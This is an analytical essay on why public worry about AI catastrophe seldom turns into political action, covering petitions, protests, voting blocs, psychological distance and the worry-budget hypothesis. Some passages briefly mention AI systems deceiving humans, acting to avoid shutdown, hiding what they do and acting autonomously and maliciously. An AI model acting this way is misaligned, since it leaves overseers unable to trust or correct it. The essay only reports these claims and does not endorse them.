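Signing a petition is the weakest form of political behaviour because it takes only a minute. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 30,000 signatures on its March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Its October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed within days. Even if all of them had been American adults, that would be about one adult in 2,600, when Verasight was finding 67% support for a pause. Part of this gap exists because only some of the people who agreed with the petition heard about it.

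Protesting takes more effort, and far fewer people do it. On 28 February 2026 a couple of hundred people marched through King's Cross in London, where OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have offices, according to MIT Technology Review. By comparison, the campaign group 350.org counted 7.6 million people at climate strikes around the world between 20 and 27 September 2019. Organisers have reason to count generously, but even if that figure was ten times too high, the AI march was still thousands of times smaller.

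The comparison is unfair in one respect, because climate protest had longer to develop. The 2019 climate strikes came 31 years after the scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun, whereas most people first heard in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. Climate protest also grew suddenly. Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone in August 2018, a little over a year before the 2019 strikes drew 7.6 million people. Even that was only about one in a thousand of the world's population. Most people who believe in climate change have never marched over it, so we should expect few people to protest about AI too.

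Opposition to particular data centres has also led to protests, such as one pictured in Newsweek outside the municipal building in Kenilworth, New Jersey, on 21 October 2026. These protests should be counted separately because, as with the local ballot measures, fear of catastrophe may have played no part.

Contacts with officials are harder to count. Campaign groups can count messages sent through their websites, but clicking to send a ready-made letter is closer to signing a petition than to phoning a senator's office. Congressional offices could tell the difference, but they don't publish totals. A survey asking people whether they have ever contacted an official about AI, and what they said, would be more useful, though some people would misremember or exaggerate.

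Donations to the cause are large, but they come mostly from a narrow group. Gage reports that political committees favouring AI safety or campaigning against the industry had spent $44.4 million by 6 November. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the safety network. Gage lists AI-company employees, teachers' unions and established Democratic donors among the other backers. The totals show that some wealthy, well-informed people care intensely about AI policy. We can learn little from them about the many adults who think AI is moving too fast, because a few large gifts can add up to as much as a million small ones.

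Consumers have also tried boycotts. At the end of February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US military, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, but they counted people who had only shared the campaign online. Sensor Tower, an outside firm that tracks app use, estimated that American removals of the ChatGPT app on 28 February were 295% higher than the day before. However, people were acting on worries about surveillance and weapons, and many switched to Anthropic's chatbot, which punished OpenAI's decision without slowing AI down.

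Some surveys ask people whether they would sign, donate or vote on an issue, but their answers should count for less than actual behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, suggest how much less. They pooled 47 experiments that succeeded in changing what people intended to do. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. Most of those experiments concerned personal habits such as exercise, which people control more directly than politics, so the discount for political intentions could be larger.

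### Can a small bloc of intense voters decide elections?

Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network, thinks an issue can matter politically even if most voters rank it low. He describes politics as "stitching together intense voters", even when they are few. Hashim and colleagues support this view with the examples of gun safety and abortion. They say neither has ever been among most voters' top five issues, but each has enough single-issue voters to swing elections.

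A bloc of single-issue AI voters can swing only close races. Suppose the bloc is 1% of voters and would otherwise have split evenly between two candidates. If they all back the same one, the margin moves by one percentage point. It moves by two if they would all have backed the opponent, and doesn't move if they would have backed the same candidate anyway. A bloc of 0.5%, the top of the range in the Times/Siena national poll, could therefore decide only races within half a point, or one point in the most favourable case. For a bloc of 3%, the limits are three and six points. Control of Congress can depend on a handful of races that close, so even a small bloc could matter if its members live in the right places and agree on what they want.

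Guns and abortion had much larger blocs than AI seems to have now. In the networks' 2022 exit poll, 27% of voters picked abortion from a list of five issues as the one that mattered most to them, and 11% picked gun policy. A list of five inflates every share, but AI's 1% would have to grow elevenfold to match gun policy. Gallup measured intensity directly in 2024, when 32% of registered voters said they would vote only for a candidate who shared their view on abortion. Abortion's influence in those years owed a lot to how many people found it decisive, so it is a weaker example of a tiny group getting its way.

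Gun policy is a better example for Carson. It ranked below AI in this autumn's Times/Siena battleground poll, yet few politicians would conclude that they can ignore gun owners. Much of gun owners' influence comes from what they do between elections. Pew Research Center found in 2017 that 21% of gun owners had at some point contacted a public official about gun policy, compared with 12% of other adults. Gun-rights groups have also spent decades telling their members how each candidate has voted. A bloc of AI voters would need similar habits and organisation, which seem to be at an early stage, judging by the protest and petition numbers.

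AI has one advantage over both issues because few voters are on the other side. A candidate who courts people opposed to abortion will lose some who support abortion rights. But AP-NORC and YouGov found only small minorities who thought AI was moving too slowly or wanted less regulation. A candidate could therefore promise strict rules for AI companies and offend few people other than donors.

The midterm results don't show whether a bloc of voters with intense views on AI decided any races. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats by the time it published were AI boosters, and reported that boosters were the most likely to lose. But it didn't give the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If that was also about 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, according to Gage, who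 warns that the effect of campaign money is hard to separate from the national wave. The effect of AI voters is hard to separate from it too.

The other direct comparison, an analysis cited by Reason, found the opposite. Democrats who put data centres at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing them. Candidates in hard races may also have been more willing to try a new issue, in which case they would have done worse anyway. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts, proposes that Republicans' links to an unpopular industry may have hurt them. The researchers' August survey found that 65% of 1,000 adults opposed data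 centres, but that figure doesn't measure how strongly they felt.

It is also unclear whether people who rank AI first would vote together. Some want to stop a data centre, while others fear for their jobs or for human survival, so a candidate might satisfy one group and disappoint the rest. Pollsters could find out by adapting Gallup's abortion question to AI, then asking those who say yes which policy they would insist on. They would need a very large sample because the bloc is probably small. In a typical poll of 1,200 people, a 1% bloc would be 12 respondents, too few to show whether they agree.

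## Does AI catastrophe feel too distant to act on?

Voters in Jain's June 2026 poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Discussing the results, Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs said they think this explains why so many voters could expect AI to drive humanity extinct without ranking it among their top issues. They argue that the danger "stays theoretical" until people see its effects in their own lives.

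The psychological-distance explanation is that AI catastrophe feels too remote for people to act on. Two industries are too few to support it, because they differ from the rest in many ways besides their exposure to AI. But psychologists have a detailed theory of how distance affects people's thinking, and climate researchers have tested for more than a decade whether distance stops people from acting.

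### From distance to inaction

In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, Trope and Liberman (2010) observe that people directly experience only themselves, here and now. People have to imagine everything else, such as next year, another country, a stranger's life or an event that may never happen. Trope and Liberman call these mental pictures construals and argue that the farther something is from direct experience, the more abstract its construal.

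Applied to AI catastrophe, the explanation has four steps:

1. A person thinks the danger is far off in at least one respect. It might come in 2060 (time), start in a foreign laboratory (place), hurt mainly people unlike oneself (social group), or probably never happen (likelihood).
2. The person therefore pictures it in general terms, as "AI getting out of control", rather than as a local hospital losing power on a particular morning.
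3. One kind of distance adds to the others. A danger that people place in 2060 also seems less likely, and more like somebody else's problem.
4. The abstract picture causes little fear and suggests nothing in particular to do, so the person does nothing.

Most of the experimental support is for steps 2 and 3. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) cites studies in which people were better at recognising an object from fragments of a picture (the Gestalt Completion Test) when they had been thinking about the distant future. Thinking about a faraway time seems to help people see the whole but makes them worse at tasks that depend on detail.

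Step 4 doesn't follow from the theory. Values are abstract too, and Trope and Liberman found that thinking from a distance helps people make choices that match their core values. Someone who cares about humanity's survival might therefore act on that value more readily when thinking about 2060 than when thinking about next week. Spence and colleagues contrast this with Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's goal-setting research, which found that people achieve more with specific goals than when told to do their best. Both findings could be true if abstract thinking reminds people what they want and concrete thinking helps them act on it.

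Extinction is also an unusual case for the theory because it can't be distant in every way. An AI that killed everyone would kill respondents, along with their families and neighbours, wherever it started. People who understand this can still think of extinction as unlikely or distant in time, but not as something that happens only to others. Smaller catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic that killed millions, could be distant in all four ways.

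### What climate researchers found

Spence and colleagues conducted the first thorough study of all four distances for climate change. The polling firm Ipsos MORI interviewed 1,822 people in Britain face to face between January and March 2010. Climate change didn't seem especially distant to them even then. Asked when Britain would start to feel the effects, 41% said it already had, and very few chose a date more than 50 years away or "never". About 53% thought climate change was likely to affect their local area, and 30% disagreed.

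People reported more concern about climate change when they thought its effects were more certain and would come sooner, reach their own area and affect people like themselves. Together, these measures of distance accounted for about 54% of the variation in concern. People who saw climate change as closer were also more prepared to reduce their energy use to help tackle it.

The researchers then combined their measures into one distance scale. Each extra point of distance was associated with 0.57 points less preparedness to cut energy use, or 0.14 points after controlling for concern. Concern therefore accounted for about three quarters of the link, which is consistent with the idea that people worry more about threats that feel close, and that this worry makes them more willing to act.

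This result should be treated with some caution because it comes from a single survey and measures what people told an interviewer they were prepared to do. The distance scale also measures doubt about climate change. Four of its nine components were the views that climate change isn't caused by humans, that it may not be happening, that people exaggerate it and that scientists disagree about it. People who think climate change is exaggerated are unlikely to cut their energy use because of it, however near or far its effects seem.

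One kind of distance was associated with more willingness to act. People who thought climate change would mostly affect developing countries were more prepared to cut their energy use than people who didn't, even after the researchers accounted for how concerned they were. Perhaps they felt a duty towards people who had done less to cause the problem. If so, campaigners who told them that the danger was close to home might weaken that reason to act.

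Experiments offer better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can make the danger feel closer to some people than to others. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* (2016) reports two such experiments. Participants who focused on distant effects relied more on their scepticism when judging the risk and deciding what to support, while those who focused on near effects relied more on their fear. Closeness changed how people decided, as construal level theory predicts, but the researchers concluded that making climate change feel closer would not by itself increase engagement. The finding on fear also appeared only when participants reported how afraid they were, not when the researchers tried to make them afraid.

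Some messages don't make the danger feel closer in the first place. In *Whose house is on fire*, Seger, Burkardt and colleagues tried to make climate change feel closer in time or closer to people like the participants, but this did not consistently change how distant it felt. When a message fails in this way, unchanged attitudes can't show whether closeness matters.

van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the whole literature. Their review covered 27 opinion polls, according to Reynolds (2024), and they concluded that most people see climate change as happening now and nearby. They also concluded that people who see it as more distant don't necessarily act less, and that reducing the distance doesn't reliably increase action. Grist reported that of the 30 studies that tested messages meant to make climate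 change feel closer, more than 80% found no evidence that they worked.

Counting studies in this way can miss a small effect, because each study may have too few participants to detect it. A small effect would also fit the 63-country study described earlier, in which closeness strengthened belief. Still, if distance were the main reason people don't act, most of the 30 studies should have found an effect.

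Most people see climate change as close and still do little about it politically, so closeness isn't enough to produce action. This weakens the idea that distance explains inaction on AI risk, but doesn't rule it out, because an AI catastrophe hasn't happened to anyone and could feel more distant than climate change ever did.

### When people expect dangerous AI

Americans once expected advanced AI sooner than the experts did. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a 2018 survey in which the public's answers implied a 50% chance that machines would reach roughly human-level ability at most work by 2026. Another study from that period found that the median AI expert gave a 50% chance by 2061, while the median reader of a news article about AI said 2039. If distance in time were the main obstacle to action, the public should then have been more eager than the experts to regulate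 AI. Yet AI hardly featured in American elections until 2026. Many of those respondents may have expected powerful AI soon without thinking it would be dangerous.

For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), the Umeå University sociologists Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited a random sample of Swedish adults to take a survey and received 1,026 responses between June and October 2024. They asked whether AI would lead to various outcomes, including superintelligent machines beyond human control, and then asked only those who said yes when they expected that outcome.

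| Outcome | Within 10 years | In 11–20 years | In more than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 21% | 4% | 17% |
| A major increase in unemployment | 28% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| AI that does all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 10% | 5% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 14% | 11% | 66% |

Two thirds of Swedes thought that uncontrollable superintelligence would never come. Of the third who expected it, only 28% thought it would arrive within ten years, and 32% thought it would take more than twenty. Most of those who expected mass unemployment thought it would happen within a decade. But even if everyone who expected uncontrollable superintelligence had thought it was near, they would still have been a minority.

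These answers are probably not firm forecasts. More respondents expected superintelligence beyond human control (34%) than expected AI that could do every job (28%), though a machine that humans can't control would presumably be very capable. Fors Connolly and colleagues warn that wording affects even specialists' answers to such questions. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, but when asked about automating all occupations, they gave the same chance by 2116.

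Americans seem less likely to think that very powerful AI will never come. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results of the Future of Life Institute poll described earlier. Two thirds of respondents expected superhuman AI to be developed, 23% thought that technical limits or government would prevent it, and very few chose "never" when asked for a date. They expected it to take much longer than AI that matches human experts, and few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Before asking, the pollsters described superhuman AI and said that companies intended to build it, which probably made it seem more real. The comparison is also limited because the Swedish question was about losing control, which people can doubt even if they expect superhuman AI.

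There is little evidence on whether people who expect dangerous AI sooner support stricter policies or take more action. Bryson Gillette found that adults who scored higher on a quiz about what AI can already do were more likely to expect superhuman AI and to support stronger regulation. Among the highest scorers, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But the quiz's correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly reflected how dangerous people already thought AI was.

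*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), using several rounds of the AIMS survey, reports that between 2021 and 2023 Americans came to expect sentient AI sooner, perceived more threat from AI, and became more supportive of bans on technology related to AI sentience. The distance explanation predicts this pattern, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could have caused all three changes.

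Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of dates more directly. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts, in which experts predicted that AI would replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally didn't increase concern about losing jobs, or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Reading any of the texts increased concern about unemployment but didn't change the policies people supported.

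In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Menon and Zhang describe people's beliefs about automation as stubborn. Reading forecasts barely changed respondents' estimates of when jobs would disappear, so most people who read that AI would replace workers by 2026 didn't come to feel that this was so close. The experiment shows that quoting an early forecast is a weak way to make people feel urgency, but people who truly believed the forecast might have reacted differently.

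### Did public urgency follow the experts?

Forecasters now expect powerful AI much sooner than they did a few years ago. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers collectively gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2027. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029.

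*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028. On 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with a broad range of human abilities. These forecasters use different definitions, and none of these dates is a forecast of catastrophe.

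The public hasn't had time to respond to the November forecasts. AP-NORC and Quinnipiac polled in September, and the midterm elections took place a week before the AI Futures Project's update. Older polls do show how people responded as AI advanced between 2023 and the spring of 2026. In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected. But in the three series compared earlier, neither concern about extinction nor the belief that AI does more harm than good was higher in 2026 than in 2023.

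There were some signs of change by the autumn. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that the risk of AI escaping human control had been "emerging as a more pressing concern", and that even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. This was the reporters' judgement, not a trend in the poll. A photograph in the article showed what the caption called "a small group" of people with signs outside New York's City Hall on 5 October, before a council hearing on AI safety.

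People may be partly right to feel that AI catastrophe is distant. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. Axios also described recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so the gap may be closing. Experts don't offer a firm estimate of how likely catastrophe is. Hinton, who has put the chance at 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". A voter who follows this debate could reasonably decide that powerful AI is near and still not know how worried to be.

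### What happened when researchers made risks feel closer

*The As-If Machine*, by researchers at the University of Michigan, is the most detailed recent test of closeness. The researchers wanted to give people something like the experience of an event that hasn't happened. Their system asks people about their lives and uses the answers to start a story in which a future event happens to them. Participants continue the story, and the AI suggests short continuations they can accept or ignore.

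The first experiment randomly assigned 1,007 American adults to three groups. One group spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. The second read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer was cured thanks to scientific research. The third used the first group's writing system to write about an unrelated subject, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The second experiment used the same design with 894 participants, but its subject was a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life.

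The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, which show how large a difference is compared with the usual variation between people.

| Effect of writing the personalised story | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
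| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not statistically significant) | 0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means that the typical person who wrote a personalised story felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the expert's story, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The gain in closeness was almost identical in the two experiments, but the change in attitudes was more than three times as large for satellites as for science funding.

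The difference fits the researchers' suspicion that closeness changes minds most where opinions aren't yet settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity in the previous two years, and ideology predicted people's views on science funding better than their views on cybersecurity. In the science experiment, the attitudes of participants who knew little about the subject changed by 0.32 standard deviations compared with readers of the expert's story, while the others' attitudes hardly changed.

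It is less clear that closeness caused the changes in attitude. Participants answered the questions on closeness and policy in the same session, and the researchers randomly assigned the stories but couldn't assign how close the danger felt. People who wrote about a satellite attack may also have learned how much of daily life, including card payments, depends on satellites. About a third of the substantive positive comments in that experiment were about discovering this. Someone who learns it has a new reason to support spending on cybersecurity, whether or not the danger feels closer.

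The closeness questions also covered only part of what psychologists mean by distance. Participants rated how easily they could imagine the effects on themselves and how relevant the issue felt to their lives. The questions did not cover when an attack might happen or how likely it was. The experiments therefore show that AI can make a risk feel more personal, but not that it makes the risk seem nearer in time or more likely.

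Neither experiment measured behaviour. In the satellite study, participants rated how likely they were to vote against a candidate or ballot measure that cut cybersecurity funding and to oppose a politician who proposed cuts. Participants who did the writing task scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on these intentions than those who read the expert's story. Webb and Sheeran found that behaviour changes a little over half as much as intentions do, which would reduce the effect to about 0.22. That would still be worthwhile for six or seven minutes of writing, but the estimate assumes that the effect lasts until an election, and the researchers measured intentions immediately after the task.

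A story about AI catastrophe would also be harder to believe. The most common complaint in the satellite study was that the scenario was implausible, which came up in 29 of 78 substantive negative comments. One participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Concrete details helped some people imagine the event but made others doubt it. If people find a satellite attack far-fetched, many will probably feel the same about an AI that escapes its makers' control, and a vivid story might leave them more doubtful than a dry one.

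### Distance or disbelief?

Trope and Liberman count low likelihood as a kind of distance, so by their definition a person who thinks AI catastrophe will never happen feels very far from it. Separating disbelief from distance is more useful for explaining inaction. People who think the danger is real but distant may act if someone helps them picture it. People who don't believe in it need evidence rather than a more vivid picture.

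Disbelief probably explains a good deal of the inaction. Two thirds of the Swedish sample thought that uncontrollable superintelligence would never come. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, only the text that put AI's arrival in 2060 significantly increased worry about losing one's job. If distance were the obstacle, earlier dates should have increased worry more. Menon and Zhang suggest that the later date may have seemed more credible. If so, the earlier dates made the danger seem closer but less believable, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

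But disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because people who do believe in the danger don't rank AI much higher than other people do. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only about 2% of all voters both thought so and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. Since 6% of all voters ranked AI that high, the rate among everyone else was about 4 in 73, or roughly one in eighteen. These figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but they suggest that believing extinction is likely barely changes how people rank AI.

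People who believe AI could cause extinction may not act on that belief because the danger seems far off. In the Rethink Priorities poll, far more people thought extinction at least moderately likely within fifty years than within ten. Jain's question gave no time frame, so the people who said extinction was likely may have been thinking of the next century. They might also have answered without much conviction, or thought that nothing could be done. Jain's results don't show which explanation is right.

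Some existing survey questions would help answer this. In 2023 YouGov asked people how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years, and asked only those who hadn't called extinction from AI "impossible" how concerned they were about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, before and after the talk, on how likely they thought a catastrophe was, how confident they were in that estimate and how much priority it deserved. Neither survey asked what people had done about AI.

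An experiment could separate distance from disbelief by varying both the date and the probability people are given. Four groups would read the same account of an AI catastrophe, but each would see a different combination of expert forecasts, with the date around 2029 or 2059 and the chance 2% or 20%. Participants would then say how likely they thought the catastrophe was, when it would come if it did, and how easily they could picture it. Finally, researchers would offer them a real petition to sign.

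If distance in time holds people back, more people should sign after reading about 2029 than about 2059, whichever probability they read. If disbelief holds them back, the groups that read the 20% probability should sign more, and the date should matter little. The three questions would show whether the texts worked as intended. If people who read about 2029 thought the catastrophe less likely than people who read about 2059 did, the early date would have made the warning less credible, as it may have done in Menon and Zhang's study. If nobody's estimates moved, the experiment would show only that the texts had failed to change them.

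The experiment would have to be large, because few people sign petitions. If 5% signed after reading one version and 7% after reading another, researchers would need about 2,200 readers of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of that size is feasible, because Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI's effects on the economy and recorded whether they signed petitions on Change.org.

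## Does worry about AI compete with other worries?

The worry-budget hypothesis is another possible reason why people who expect an AI catastrophe seldom act on it. They may find the danger easy to picture but have little worry left for it because they are already worried about prices, war or a sick parent. Climate research suggests the hypothesis is probably wrong about emotion, because people seem able to worry about several dangers at once. There is much better evidence that people can attend to only a few dangers at a time.

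### Where the worry budget came from

In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer studied whether people would rather have two emotional events on the same day or on different days, and found that people tended to want bad news spread out. They proposed that coping with a loss uses up a limited resource, which recovers with time.

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, applied the idea to climate change. She argued that worry does more than calculation to make people protect themselves, and that statistics about global warming cause little worry. But she warned that if campaigners made warming more frightening, concern about other dangers could fall, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". She cited Linville and Fischer in support, but their experiments were about the timing of people's own gains and losses,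 so they are indirect evidence about public dangers.

Weber's more direct evidence came from an experiment with Argentine farmers, who rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of inputs and the price of crops at harvest. They faced the same planting decisions in two scenarios, but in the second they received a forecast of La Niña, a Pacific weather pattern that would mean a poor growing season. Their worry about climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although the political situation was the same. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

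The farmers rated each worry separately, so raising one rating didn't require them to lower another. But they were rating risks to a particular planting decision, and the forecast gave them a new reason to think about the weather. Politics may have been less on their minds for a few minutes. Weber's other example is that Americans seemed less concerned about the environment and civil liberties after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when terrorism became a leading fear. This could also be a change in what people were thinking about.

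### Emotion, attention and the political agenda

The term "worry budget" may refer to any of three limits, which differ in what they predict for concern about AI when a war breaks out.

| What is limited | How researchers can observe it | What happens to AI when a war breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion: how much a person can worry | The same people rate each worry separately, at different times | People say they are less worried about AI than before |
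| Attention: how much people and the media can think and talk about | News coverage, online searches and posts | People read and talk about AI less, but are as worried as before when a pollster asks |
| The political agenda: how many issues can decide a vote or get a legislature's time | Issue rankings and legislative activity | AI falls down the list, even if people are just as worried |

The hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry doesn't explain very well why people who report a lot of worry about AI rarely act on it. If other dangers were using up that capacity, few people would say they are worried when pollsters ask about AI directly, but many do. The hypothesis might explain why worry about AI isn't higher.

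People may tell pollsters they are "concerned" about AI without feeling much worry. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that most Americans worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Other worries may leave them little room to worry about AI, but people who think AI is harmless, or who rarely think about it, would give the same answer.

Limits on attention and on the political agenda fit the gap between belief and action better, since both allow a person to sincerely worry about AI and still vote on something else.

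### How an issue can fall in the rankings when nobody worries less

Polls that ask for the single most important issue can't test the worry-budget hypothesis, because the shares must add up to 100%. If a war begins and some voters change their answer from AI to the war, the share naming AI falls even if those voters are as worried about AI as before.

| Most important issue | Before the war | After the war begins |
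|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 50 | 35 |
| Health care | 25 | 17 |
| War | 5 | 35 |
| AI | 8 | 5 |
| Everything else | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Thirty voters have switched to naming the war, including three who used to name AI. Suppose the pollster also asked each of them to rate their worries from 0 to 10. The three who used to name AI rated their worry about it 8 both times, while their worry about war rose from 4 to 9. The share of voters naming AI has fallen by more than a third, although nobody worries about it any less.

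If the war ended and the thirty voters returned to their old answers, AI would rise from 5% back to 8%, and a campaigner could easily mistake this for growing alarm about AI. Polls that let people name two or three issues have the same problem to a lesser degree. Only polls that ask people to rate each issue separately avoid it completely.

### What happened to climate worry when Covid-19 arrived

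The pandemic gave researchers a rare chance to test the hypothesis, because a frightening new danger reached almost everyone within a few months. For *Credible Threat*, Ann Bostrom and colleagues surveyed 3,203 US adults in mid-April 2020, randomly assigning each person ten short questions, mostly about either the coronavirus or climate change. For 800 people, 400 from each group, the last question listed six kinds of research the government could fund, three on pandemics (such as vaccines) and three on climate change (such as renewable energy). People could choose as many as they liked.

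The earlier questions clearly affected people's answers. Those who had answered questions about climate change ticked an average of 1.00 of the three climate items, compared with 0.61 for those who had answered questions about the coronavirus. Support for pandemic research averaged 1.72 items after the coronavirus questions and 1.45 after the climate questions. Yet people who supported more research on one danger also tended to support more on the other, with a correlation of 0.41 after the researchers accounted for political orientation.

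The researchers thought their findings gave some support to both the worry budget and the opposite idea, that concern about one shared danger goes with concern about others. The drop in support is better evidence for a limit on attention than for one on emotion. A few survey questions can hardly have used up people's capacity to worry, but they could easily have affected what people had in mind when they reached the list. No group answered questions on a neutral subject, so the coronavirus questions may have lowered support for climate research, or the climate questions may have raised it.

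If people divided a fixed amount of concern among issues, those who gave more support to one should give less to another. The positive correlation is therefore a problem for the idea of a worry budget, though it may arise because some respondents agree with many survey items regardless of how concerned they are.

Evensen and colleagues surveyed people in the UK before and during the pandemic and found that their views on how serious climate change was hardly changed. The only significant drop, on how serious it was for "you and your family", was 0.10 points on a five-point scale. During a strict lockdown, respondents were almost evenly split on whether Covid-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the UK's future (43% to 42%). For the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% Covid-19.

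The share of tweets about climate change fell from 0.145% to 0.064% during the pandemic. Because shares must add up to 100%, pandemic tweets would have lowered the share of other subjects, but this effect is too small to explain the fall. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the total. Even if all pandemic tweets had made up ten times that share and reduced the shares of all other subjects proportionally, the climate share would have fallen only to about 0.123%.

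This is good evidence against a limit on how much people can worry, but Evensen and colleagues didn't measure worry directly. They asked people whether climate change was real and how serious it was, and a person can consider a danger serious without feeling anxious about it. The researchers recommended that future studies measure feelings more directly.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured both how much people in the United States, Italy and China worried about various threats and how much attention they paid to them. They also used data from Twitter and the news. As attention to Covid-19 and worry about it increased, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. A large American sample followed over time gave the same result. The researchers, who included Weber herself, concluded that there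 may be a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

War might be a harder test, since it can threaten people's lives every day. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023, during the full-scale Russian invasion. The survey asked how much the war had affected people's lives and how worried they were about suffering bad weather linked to climate change within three years. About 56% of those who said the war had changed their lives completely were highly concerned about such weather, compared with about 44% of those it had affected least.

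This is the opposite of what the worry budget predicts, and the difference remained after Błaszczyk and Dyczek accounted for age, sex and region. But they surveyed people only once, and anxious people may report high worry on both questions. Some respondents may also have confused climate change with the environmental damage caused by the war.

Company leaders may react the same way. According to *The Effect of Coronavirus Exposure on CEO Perceptions of Climate Change*, chief executives' average rating of climate risk rose from 3.57 on a five-point scale before the outbreak to 4.03 after it became a pandemic. The rise alone doesn't show that the pandemic caused it.

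Some studies did find a decline. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite one that detected a small drop in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic. They also cite survey experiments by Genschel and colleagues, in which mentioning Covid-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies. As in the American experiment, the researchers reminded people of another crisis and then asked what they supported. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, describes studies in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts, but calls the evidence on the hypothesis mixed.

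These results might not carry over to AI. Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, which it perhaps was not during the 2008 recession. AI catastrophe is a much newer subject for most people, so worry about it may be easier to push aside, as worry about the climate perhaps once was.

### Does talk of extinction distract from AI's present harms?

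Some critics of extinction warnings worry that the public, and then governments, will neglect biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs because of them. Soon after the heads of the AI companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editors said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

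In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public from those harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in studies.

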